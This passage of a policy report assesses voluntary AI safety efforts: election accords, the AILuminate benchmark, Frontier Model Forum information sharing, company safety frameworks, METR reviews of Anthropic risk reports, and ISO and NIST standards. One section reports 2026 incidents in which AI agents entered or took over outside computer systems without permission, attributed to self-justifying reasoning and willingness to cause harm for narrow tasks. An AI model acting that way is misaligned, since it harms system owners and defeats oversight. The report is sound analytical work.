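To test whether the guidance changed companies' vocabulary, a researcher could count how often their policies use "direct disclosure" before and after 2023. This would measure familiarity with the guidance, not compliance, because a company can adopt the term and still fail to label its content.

The Partnership's largest claim of indirect influence is that C2PA, a specification several major companies now use, grew out of conversations between Partnership members at a 2019 meeting. The meeting could have helped bring together the two earlier projects that C2PA combined. Emails or minutes from 2019 could settle whether the companies behind those projects were already planning to cooperate.

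In 2020, the Partnership also launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, and Stanford HAI uses it as its main source for AI incidents. The database is useful to outsiders whether or not members follow the Partnership's guidance. It is unknown whether it has led companies to prevent any incidents.

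### The Munich election accord

Technology companies announced the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, in a year when more than 40 countries were due to hold elections. Its 27 signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They made eight commitments, including developing tools such as watermarks, detecting and responding to deceptive election content, working with civil society and telling the public what they were doing.

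Civil-society groups were not parties to the accord, and it gave them no way to audit the companies. CyberScoop reports that Larry Norden of the Brennan Center (a law and policy institute) and the scholar David Evan Harris asked companies to publish monthly reports on their election policies and their spending on detection. The accord didn't require these reports.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed the accord's results a year later. About 85% of the companies gave some information about their progress when US Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half submitted an update for the accord's website that September, and only 12 of the 27 answered a request from the Brennan Center in December. On average, the reports addressed about two thirds of the eight commitments. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI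 and TikTok responded all three times.

The responses also varied in quality. Google told Warner about specific spending, including €25 million for a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what they did. Stability AI cited its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, another voluntary pledge, as evidence that it was helping the industry.

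These findings reflect what companies reported more than what they did. The reviewers accepted the companies' statements without verifying them, and 65.5% of the ratings for unmet commitments went to companies that had submitted no report, according to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). A company could have met a commitment without reporting it. Ratings also varied with the document reviewed. Google earned "partially met" for its website update on public education but "met" for its more detailed letter to Warner on the same commitment.

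In another example from the Brennan Center's rating notes (2025), Adobe's report did not mention tools for detecting AI-generated content, because the company considered existing detection technology ineffective and had concentrated on recording where content came from. Adobe may have been right about the technology, but it had signed an accord that included detection. The accord set no measurable targets, so companies could emphasise whichever commitments suited their existing work.

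Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reached a similar conclusion, calling the commitments an admirable start but criticising their lack of concrete benchmarks. The Brennan Center noted that there was no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing the outcome of a major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the accord worked, because nobody knows how much deceptive content there would have been without it.

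The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. The fund would resemble the central one that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment. The auditors would also need access to information that companies don't normally publish, such as how much deceptive content their systems missed.

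### AILuminate and the problem of voluntary test results

MLCommons, a consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, has a benchmark called AILuminate that tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons wrote more than 24,000 prompts for each language and keeps half of them private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test. It uses other AI models to check whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules.

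The grade depends on how a system compares with a reference based on two of the safest small open-weight models. Suppose 2% of the reference's responses break the rules. A system then earns "Good" if its rate is between 1% and 3%, "Very Good" if it is below 1%, and "Poor" if it is above 6%. "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference's rate. "Good" therefore means only that a system is roughly as safe as competing systems. MLCommons also warns that a high grade shows only that its test found no critical weakness.

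Unlike the Munich accord, AILuminate produces comparable results from actual products. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received "Very Good" and GPT-4o received "Good". But their developers have long since replaced these 2024 models, so a buyer in late 2026 can learn almost nothing about current products from the grades.

Developers can also keep their results from being published. MLCommons's French results page lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA as qualifying for the benchmark but absent because the companies either prohibit benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted. According to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate, an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*, NVIDIA had representatives in the working group that developed AILuminate, so helping to write the test didn't oblige a company to publish its score.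 Naming the companies that opt out puts some pressure on them, but MLCommons removes that pressure where it anonymises systems, as in its Chinese results and its draft test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

There is little sign that developers regularly include AILuminate in their model documentation. NVIDIA's safety card for a 2026 model, in a copy hosted on GitCode, lists several other safety tests instead. Microsoft has done more to support the benchmark, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes expanding AILuminate to cover more languages. Funding or improving a benchmark does not help customers compare products, though, unless developers also publish a grade for each new model.

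Other shared safety benchmarks have the same problem. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) observed in *HELM Safety* that no mechanism ensured that developers tested major models on common safety benchmarks. They cited a review that counted 102 such benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate the most advanced models. Stanford HAI found little improvement by 2026. Almost all of seven leading models came with results on standard capability tests, but only Claude Opus 4.5 came with results on more than two of nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, which did not include AILuminate. Companies also run private safety tests, so the missing results don't mean that they do no safety testing.

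Incentives help explain the difference. High capability scores attract customers, while a safety grade may attract few, and critics can cite a mediocre one.

MLCommons is now trying to give buyers a larger role. In February 2026, it announced an assurance programme for AI reliability with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm (MLCommons, 2026). If large customers began to require a current grade on MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, developers that opted out would lose sales. However, in December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a list of risks developed with Microsoft and NVIDIA and a competing safety index that combines five evaluations, none of them AILuminate. Artificial Analysis published scores for current models at launch, which gives buyers comparing today's products a reason to use its index instead.

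## Have AI developers' own forum and public pledges changed safety practice?

Leading AI developers now publish much more about how they manage severe risks than in early 2023, and a public deadline agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit probably explains part of the change. It is harder to show that the Frontier Model Forum has changed what its six member companies do, because its most practical work is confidential.

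### What the Forum produces

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have given the Forum three tasks: developing good practice for the industry, advancing AI safety research, and setting up secure ways to share information about risks.

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's public output concerns good practice. By September 2026 its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The briefs cover questions such as how to measure the computing power used in training and how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Four of the technical reports cover the main parts of a safety framework, a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when it finds them. The fifth, from February 2026, deals with advanced cyberattacks.

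The Forum writes this guidance in consultation with its members, so a member whose procedures match the guidance may have followed it or supplied it. The Forum's list includes no dated record of members' practice that would show which happened.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which announced its first round of research grants in April 2024 and new recipients in December 2025. The fund would have changed practice if a member had begun using a test or safeguard that a grant paid for.

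### A private channel for warnings

If a researcher at one company discovers a jailbreak that also works on competitors' models, a private warning gives the competitors time to fix their models before the method spreads. The Forum first tried this informally by notifying researchers at other member firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

All the members then signed a formal agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that they may share:

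- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or weaknesses that an attacker creates by tampering with training data
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously

Sharing is voluntary, and recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing a model or improving its defences.

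Companies have a stronger incentive to share jailbreaks than to report dangerous capabilities. A company loses little by sharing a jailbreak and can expect useful warnings in return. Reporting a dangerous capability could reveal to competitors how advanced an unreleased model is. The limits on use reduce that risk, but a company can't easily check whether a competitor's staff have used what they learned.

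In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had successfully shared the information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. None of the examples was a warning about a particular model's capabilities. That fits the incentives, although three examples in a short announcement are weak evidence.

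Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reported that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name any of the improvements. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings members sent, who sent them, how quickly the recipients acted or which products changed.

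Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing an effective jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could provide evidence for its claim of success by publishing the number of warnings, the share that led to a fix and the typical delay, without revealing the methods. It could also let an independent auditor check a sample of cases.

The channel also excludes developers outside the Forum, whose models may have the same flaws. The Forum planned to test sharing with other leading AI companies, and in May 2026 it was still working on that expansion.

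### Did members use it after the 2026 incidents?

In the summer of 2026, several cases became known in which AI agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had entered or taken over outside computer systems without permission. These cases fell under the agreement, whose examples of dangerous capabilities include cyberattacks and autonomous operation.

There is no public record of members using the channel to warn each other about the incidents. The Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents on 3 June, eight weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure, but its list of publications in September included nothing about the incidents. This is weak evidence that members stayed silent, because the Forum doesn't announce individual warnings.

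According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner built the tests involved in all four cases the company assessed. A private warning could have been useful to any other developer using that partner, which would have wanted to check its own tests.

OpenAI seems to have known about one case many months before the public did, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026). Nobody outside the Forum can tell whether OpenAI warned the other members during that time, and therefore whether the channel worked in the kind of situation it was designed for.

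The Forum distinguishes sharing information with other companies from formally reporting an incident to a government. It argues that companies will share less if taking part in a private channel can trigger a legal duty to report. That concern is reasonable, but it also means the channel cannot replace public disclosure. If an agent has entered someone's system, the owner needs to know, whether or not other AI developers do.

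Preparing for an outside review had a more visible effect. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### What the White House review can show

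The review by Wang and colleagues covered eight White House commitments, using 30 indicators. By the end of 2024, the 16 companies had published evidence that satisfied 53% of the indicators on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Apple did not sign until July 2024, a year after the first group.

Companies did worst on securing their model weights. Their average score was 17% according to the study's abstract and 22.9% according to its results, and either figure is the lowest of the eight average scores. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir among the companies with no points, while the table gives it full marks.

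Averaging the table's scores separately for the six Forum members, which took the top six places, and the other ten companies shows where members led:

| Commitment | Forum members | Other companies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 75% | 10% | 65 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find weaknesses) | 67% | 17% | 50 |
| Sharing information | 83% | 35% | 48 |
| Securing model weights | 44% | 10% | 34 |
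| Research on societal risks | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% | 27 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| Marking AI content | 100% | 88% | 12 |

Forum members led by about 50 points on red-teaming and information sharing, but by only 23 on society's greatest challenges, which include medical research and public education. This is consistent with the Forum having caused the lead, since the gaps should then be largest on the subjects it works on. But companies that build the most capable models have the most reason to test them, with or without a forum. The largest gap is in rewards for people who report flaws, which large software companies had offered for years before the Forum existed.

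The timing makes it less likely that the Forum strongly influenced the scores. When scoring closed, the Forum had published eight of its 18 issue briefs, four of them in the previous two months, and none of its five technical reports. Members signed the information-sharing agreement three months later. The Forum's early briefs and private meetings could have influenced members, but most of the work it is now known for came too late to affect the scores.

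Company size doesn't explain the results well. Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce are all large, but none scored above 53%, while Anthropic was much smaller than any of them in 2024 and scored 80%. Early signature and Forum membership overlap too closely to separate their effects. The most plausible explanation is still a selection effect, in which companies already working on severe risks both founded the Forum and published more about their work.

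The review counts missing disclosure as failure, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Salesforce, for example, said that it rewarded people for finding security flaws but didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems, so it earned no point even though it may have kept the commitment.

Wang and colleagues could also be generous in their scoring, giving a company credit for constructive steps even where its other conduct worked against those steps. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

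The review's main limitation is that it has no baseline from before the commitments. An average of 53% could represent a large improvement since early 2023 or none. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment within six months of signing a pledge, so that readers can see which actions the companies would not have taken without it.

### From the Seoul pledge to published frameworks

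The Seoul pledge is easier to test because it set a deadline for publishing a specific document. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all six Forum members, as well as Cohere, G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

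Three Forum members published frameworks without waiting for the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google published one a few days before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just in time for the deadline, as did Cohere and G42, which were not in the Forum. xAI had only a draft by then. It promised a revised version within three months but did not publish one until August.

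This pattern is fairly good evidence that the deadline affected when companies published. Five companies with different businesses would be unlikely to finish such documents within days of each other by chance. The pattern also suggests that companies didn't need to join the Forum to publish, since two of the five were not members.

The Forum could still have influenced what the documents contained. It published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024, early enough for companies to use. Its brief on thresholds came out on 7 February 2025, when most of the companies must have nearly finished their documents, although members may have seen drafts of the brief earlier.

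The frameworks follow a similar logic. A developer chooses a severe harm, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon. It defines the level of capability at which a model would create a serious risk of that harm, and tests new models for it. Models that reach this threshold need stronger protections, typically including filters that block dangerous requests and better security for the model weights. The developer also specifies who in the company decides whether the protections are good enough.

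This common structure makes the documents easier to compare, but each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of its own tests and judges the results. Two companies could therefore publish similar frameworks and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

### Later revisions

Companies can also rewrite a framework when it becomes inconvenient, and revisions so far have strengthened some frameworks and loosened others. Google's September 2025 version added the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That exception matches the incentives in the two-firm model, and it means the least careful developer could influence how careful OpenAI is.

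Anthropic's changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, have caused more argument. The AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the third version for dropping commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that its models' risks were acceptable. He also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he described as weaker, with no binding rules for models that Anthropic uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the criticisms and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

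Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued more generally that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He also listed costly steps Anthropic had taken, including strict safeguards against biological misuse.

The disagreement is partly about the value of a unilateral promise. If other developers would continue anyway, a company that stops alone loses business and may do little to reduce the overall risk. But a commitment to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and a company that can drop the commitment beforehand has promised very little. The Seoul commitments made no exception for competitors' actions, so the revision appears to move Anthropic further from what it signed.

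At the same time, Anthropic has strengthened its public reporting. In October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial report on whether its models might act against human interests. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for possible future obligations under the policy. They judged the risk very low but not negligible, and published an independent review by METR alongside the report. Anthropic produced full risk reports in February and August 2026.

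Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) can't be compared directly with the one before it because it includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the rules on redaction and review. If a model falls below a threshold in one report and above it in the next, readers have to check whether the model or the threshold changed.

### Do the safeguards work?

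A company can have a detailed framework without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes an example from the company's August report. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous material. It had not noticed the gap at the time, and it revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. A document review during those eleven months could have given Anthropic full credit for having the filters.

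The incidents with AI agents also showed that a developer can know about a problem and still fail to prevent it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in its models' behaviour: reasoning that justified actions they were already inclined to take, and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents published with earlier models.

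METR's reviews are the most detailed outside assessment of Anthropic's safety claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the part of the August report on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

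If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will grow as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic's framework is meant to keep risk low as capabilities rise, but the review gives little assurance that it would. Examples shown to the reviewers but withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

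Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In May 2026, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risks from automated AI research were low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review thus seems to have affected what the company wrote, which is a smaller achievement than changing how it trains or tests models.

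METR had much greater access to internal data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

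These reviews show why it matters who applies a threshold. Anthropic and METR could agree that the immediate danger was low and still disagree about whether the models had reached the level at which Anthropic's policy called for more caution. Without an outside reviewer, the public would have had only Anthropic's answer.

### Access and independence

Anthropic now lets reviewers see more than it did a year ago. On 15 October 2026, it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

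Anthropic can still redact confidential information, and it has done so extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them.

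Under this arrangement, readers have to trust METR instead of checking the evidence themselves. That is better than trusting Anthropic alone, if METR can criticise the company without losing access. The Gujarat experiment on pollution audits suggests that paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random could help protect that independence. The AI reviews have relied on agreements between METR and the companies concerned.

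Other developers have also let METR assess them. Four of the Forum's six members, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies, and METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The Forum had published a technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025, so its guidance may have made such reviews easier to accept. To test that, a researcher would need to know whether the four companies used the guidance when they negotiated access, or had agreed to outside reviews before it existed.

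### The pledges of September 2026

Companies have continued to make voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The standards include independent audits and protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

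The audits are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor what companies did. But the accord is still voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the terms legal force. The first useful test will be whether all six companies publish audits, and whether the auditors can report a failure without the company's permission.

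Three of the Forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also working to create a standards body. OpenAI confirmed this in mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

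Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Forum has published guidance on several of these subjects but doesn't certify auditors or require members to follow its advice. The plan suggests that three of the Forum's founders see a need for a stricter body, or at least want the public to see them supporting one.

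The companies modelled their planned authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan reports that the planned authority's enforcement powers were still undefined in September. If the authority can't penalise members, it will have the same weakness as the chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme.

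## Have formal standards bodies changed how companies build and manage AI?

Formal standards bodies have created a certificate for AI companies' management procedures and, in Europe since October 2026, a recognised way to meet one part of the AI Act. There is little evidence that either has changed an AI product. The clearest effect so far has been on the law. The EU postponed duties partly because the European standards meant to support them were very late.

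### How a formal standard is made

At ISO, a standard usually starts as a proposal from a national member. If the relevant committee accepts it, a group of experts writes a draft and revises it as committee members comment. A more settled draft then goes to all the national members, who vote and comment on it. If the experts make technical changes in response, the members vote again on a final draft before ISO publishes the standard.

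CEN and CENELEC use a similar process in Europe. A working group prepares the draft, anyone with an interest can comment during a public enquiry, and the national members normally hold a formal vote on the revised text.

The process takes years because each round gives people time to object, and drafters must address the objections. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but committees are expected to try to resolve sustained opposition. Opposition is easier to resolve when companies need their products to work together, as with video encoding. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) points out that companies will use the European AI standards to meet legal requirements rather than to make their products work together, and that consensus has been particularly hard to reach on trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

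Slow drafting also limits what a committee can sensibly include in a standard. Companies often replace their AI models within a year, so a detailed test for one type of model could be out of date by the time the standard appears. Requirements about a company's procedures last longer, but meeting them shows less about its products.

### Auditing a company and testing a product

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should run its work, while a product standard sets requirements for a particular system. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An auditor using a management-system standard would ask whether the company has a procedure for finding bias, who is responsible for it and whether staff have followed it. A tester using a product standard might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and measure the difference in their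 scores.

The company could pass the audit even if its software fails the test. For example, its procedure might let a manager accept a large difference in scores after recording the reasons.

Some certificates state this limit explicitly. The Danish company Auditdata's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services" (Auditdata, 2026). It covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work, and is not proof that Auditdata's products have passed a safety test.

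### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. The standard requires a company to decide which of its activities the system covers, assign responsibilities, assess the risks, check whether its measures work and correct any problems. If an AI system could have a serious effect on individuals or society, the company must also assess that effect.

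An annex lists 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives. The company writes a Statement of Applicability, which records the controls that apply to its work and justifies leaving out the rest. Two certified companies can therefore have different controls, and a customer can't tell from the certificate alone which ones each company has.

The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or prohibit any use of AI. Dhiman explains that which risks are high or unacceptable depends on the circumstances, a contract or the law. A company that builds a chatbot for children and one that sorts invoices can hold the same certificate, though their risk assessments should be very different.

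The Irish certifier NSAI describes two stages of certification. Auditors first review the company's documents and point out gaps. They then examine whether the company has put its management system into practice and whether it works. How long they spend depends partly on how many people work on AI and how complex the AI systems are. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

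### Who holds certificates

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024, covering the services Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings.

Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate covers how AWS manages the service, not how other companies trained their models.

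Information about other leading developers is less reliable. The website AI CERTs lists Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic among the certificate holders. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and mentions IBM's Granite models. Neither source specifies what Anthropic's certificate covers. A certificate for a company's customer-support chatbot would mean much less for AI safety than one for the training and release of its most capable models.

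Official totals of certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, are hard to find. ISO's survey for 2024 covered 16 other standards but not this one (ISO, 2025). It counted 1,474,118 valid certificates for the quality-management standard, ISO 9001, and 96,709 for the information-security standard, ISO/IEC 27001. According to an unofficial glossary by Explore Agentic, the consulting firm BCG described itself in January 2026 as one of the first hundred organisations to be certified for ISO/IEC 42001. In April, the glossary listed only ten certified organisations and omitted Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

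If there were about a hundred AI certificates at the start of 2026, information-security certificates outnumbered them by nearly a thousand to one. The information-security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, is much older, so this ratio is a poor guide to how popular the AI standard will become. But that would mean very few companies had put their AI procedures through a certification audit two years after the AI standard appeared.

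### Who checks the certifiers

A buyer who relies on a certificate also relies on the competence of the organisation that issued it. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers that check companies. The American accreditation body ANAB accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, Schellman, in September 2024. The British and Dutch accreditation bodies, UKAS and RvA, have both accredited the British certifier BSI.

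Companies could buy certificates before there were AI-specific rules for the bodies issuing them. ISO (2025) published those rules that July as ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general requirements for certification bodies. By then, certificates had been available for about 19 months, according to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026). AWS got its first certificate during this period. Accreditation bodies were already applying the general requirements, so early certificates have some value, but buyers can't assume that the certifiers had met the AI-specific requirements.

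Tesseract Academy also searched 9,278 records in the UKAS public register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI announced its UKAS accreditation for the standard. An international certificate database doesn't let users list the certificates issued by a particular certifier. A buyer therefore needs the certificate number from the supplier, as well as the Statement of Applicability. Tesseract Academy sells audits of suppliers' AI claims, so it has a commercial interest in reporting these problems, but anyone can repeat the register search.

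### Does certification change development decisions?

Public certificates can't show whether formal standards bodies have changed company practice, and there is little research on the question. AWS's clean surveillance audit, for example, doesn't show whether the company changed its procedures to meet the standard or already met most of the requirements.

Large cloud companies often had a head start on ISO/IEC 42001 because it shares its structure with ISO/IEC 27001. Dhiman notes that security and compliance teams may treat the AI certificate as an extension of their existing work. Engineers may use a different framework, and lawyers may interpret the AI Act separately. A company organised this way could become certified without changing how it trains its models.

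*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models. It compared technical controls, human oversight, company governance and documentation with instruments including ISO/IEC 42001, and found that most of the mechanisms were "argued for rather than measured". The review did not evaluate certification, but it suggests that researchers have recommended such procedures much more often than they have measured their effects.

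Better evidence would come from inside certified companies. An auditor's report might show that a company had to fix a fault in its testing, and release records might then show that the corrected test delayed or changed a product. Researchers could also compare the services a company's certificate covers with similar ones it doesn't, before and after certification. Earlier research on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, used comparisons of this kind and found mixed results.

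Auditors also have a commercial reason to avoid severe findings, because the companies they audit pay them, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

### The NIST framework and the problem of reported use

NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance and has no certificate. It divides risk management into four functions, which a company selling recruitment software might apply as follows:

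- **Govern:** decide who can approve or withdraw the software.
- **Map:** identify who will use it and which applicants it could harm.
- **Measure:** test its accuracy and compare results for different groups.
- **Manage:** decide which problems to fix first, and act on them.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers 12 areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. Companies can choose the actions that suit them, which makes the framework useful to very different organisations but also makes "we use the NIST framework" a vague claim. One company might use it to plan every release, while another might only have borrowed its headings for a policy document.

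Surveys of companies normally measure reported use, so a high figure would not settle whether the framework changes practice. In a hypothetical survey, 120 of 200 companies say they use the framework, but only 50 can produce the latest risk measurements for one product when researchers ask. The reported rate of use is 60%, while the observed rate is 25%. If only 20 companies can show that the measurements led to a change in the product, the framework has influenced products at 10% of the companies at most.

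Dhiman describes the NIST framework as widely adopted and reports that it is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement. Buyers who expect it could give companies a stronger reason to use it than NIST can. Colorado's original AI law went further by recognising the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

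Following the framework doesn't automatically prepare a company for ISO certification either. NIST publishes a document that matches its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, but Tesseract Academy found that none of the document's 281 references are to the 38 controls a company must consider in its Statement of Applicability. Most are to the accompanying guidance, which uses corresponding numbers, so a company can usually work out the connection itself. The document also refers to the final draft of the standard, not the published edition.

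### Europe's late standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, according to its *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the Commission later amended its request. The committee therefore began its work before the law was final.

The European Commission's guide to the process, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, lists ten areas that the standards should cover, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It is difficult for a committee to reach consensus on these subjects because the drafters have to turn a general duty, such as adequate accuracy, into requirements that work for both medical software and recruitment tools.

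Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. These are systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming to have the main standards available in the last quarter of 2026, after the duties were due to begin.

The two organisations therefore decided to shorten their procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups for final comments. If members supported a draft at the public enquiry, the organisations could publish it without a formal vote.

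When a draft skips the formal vote, the committee addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A serious weakness found during the enquiry could therefore remain in the first published edition, which companies might use for years.

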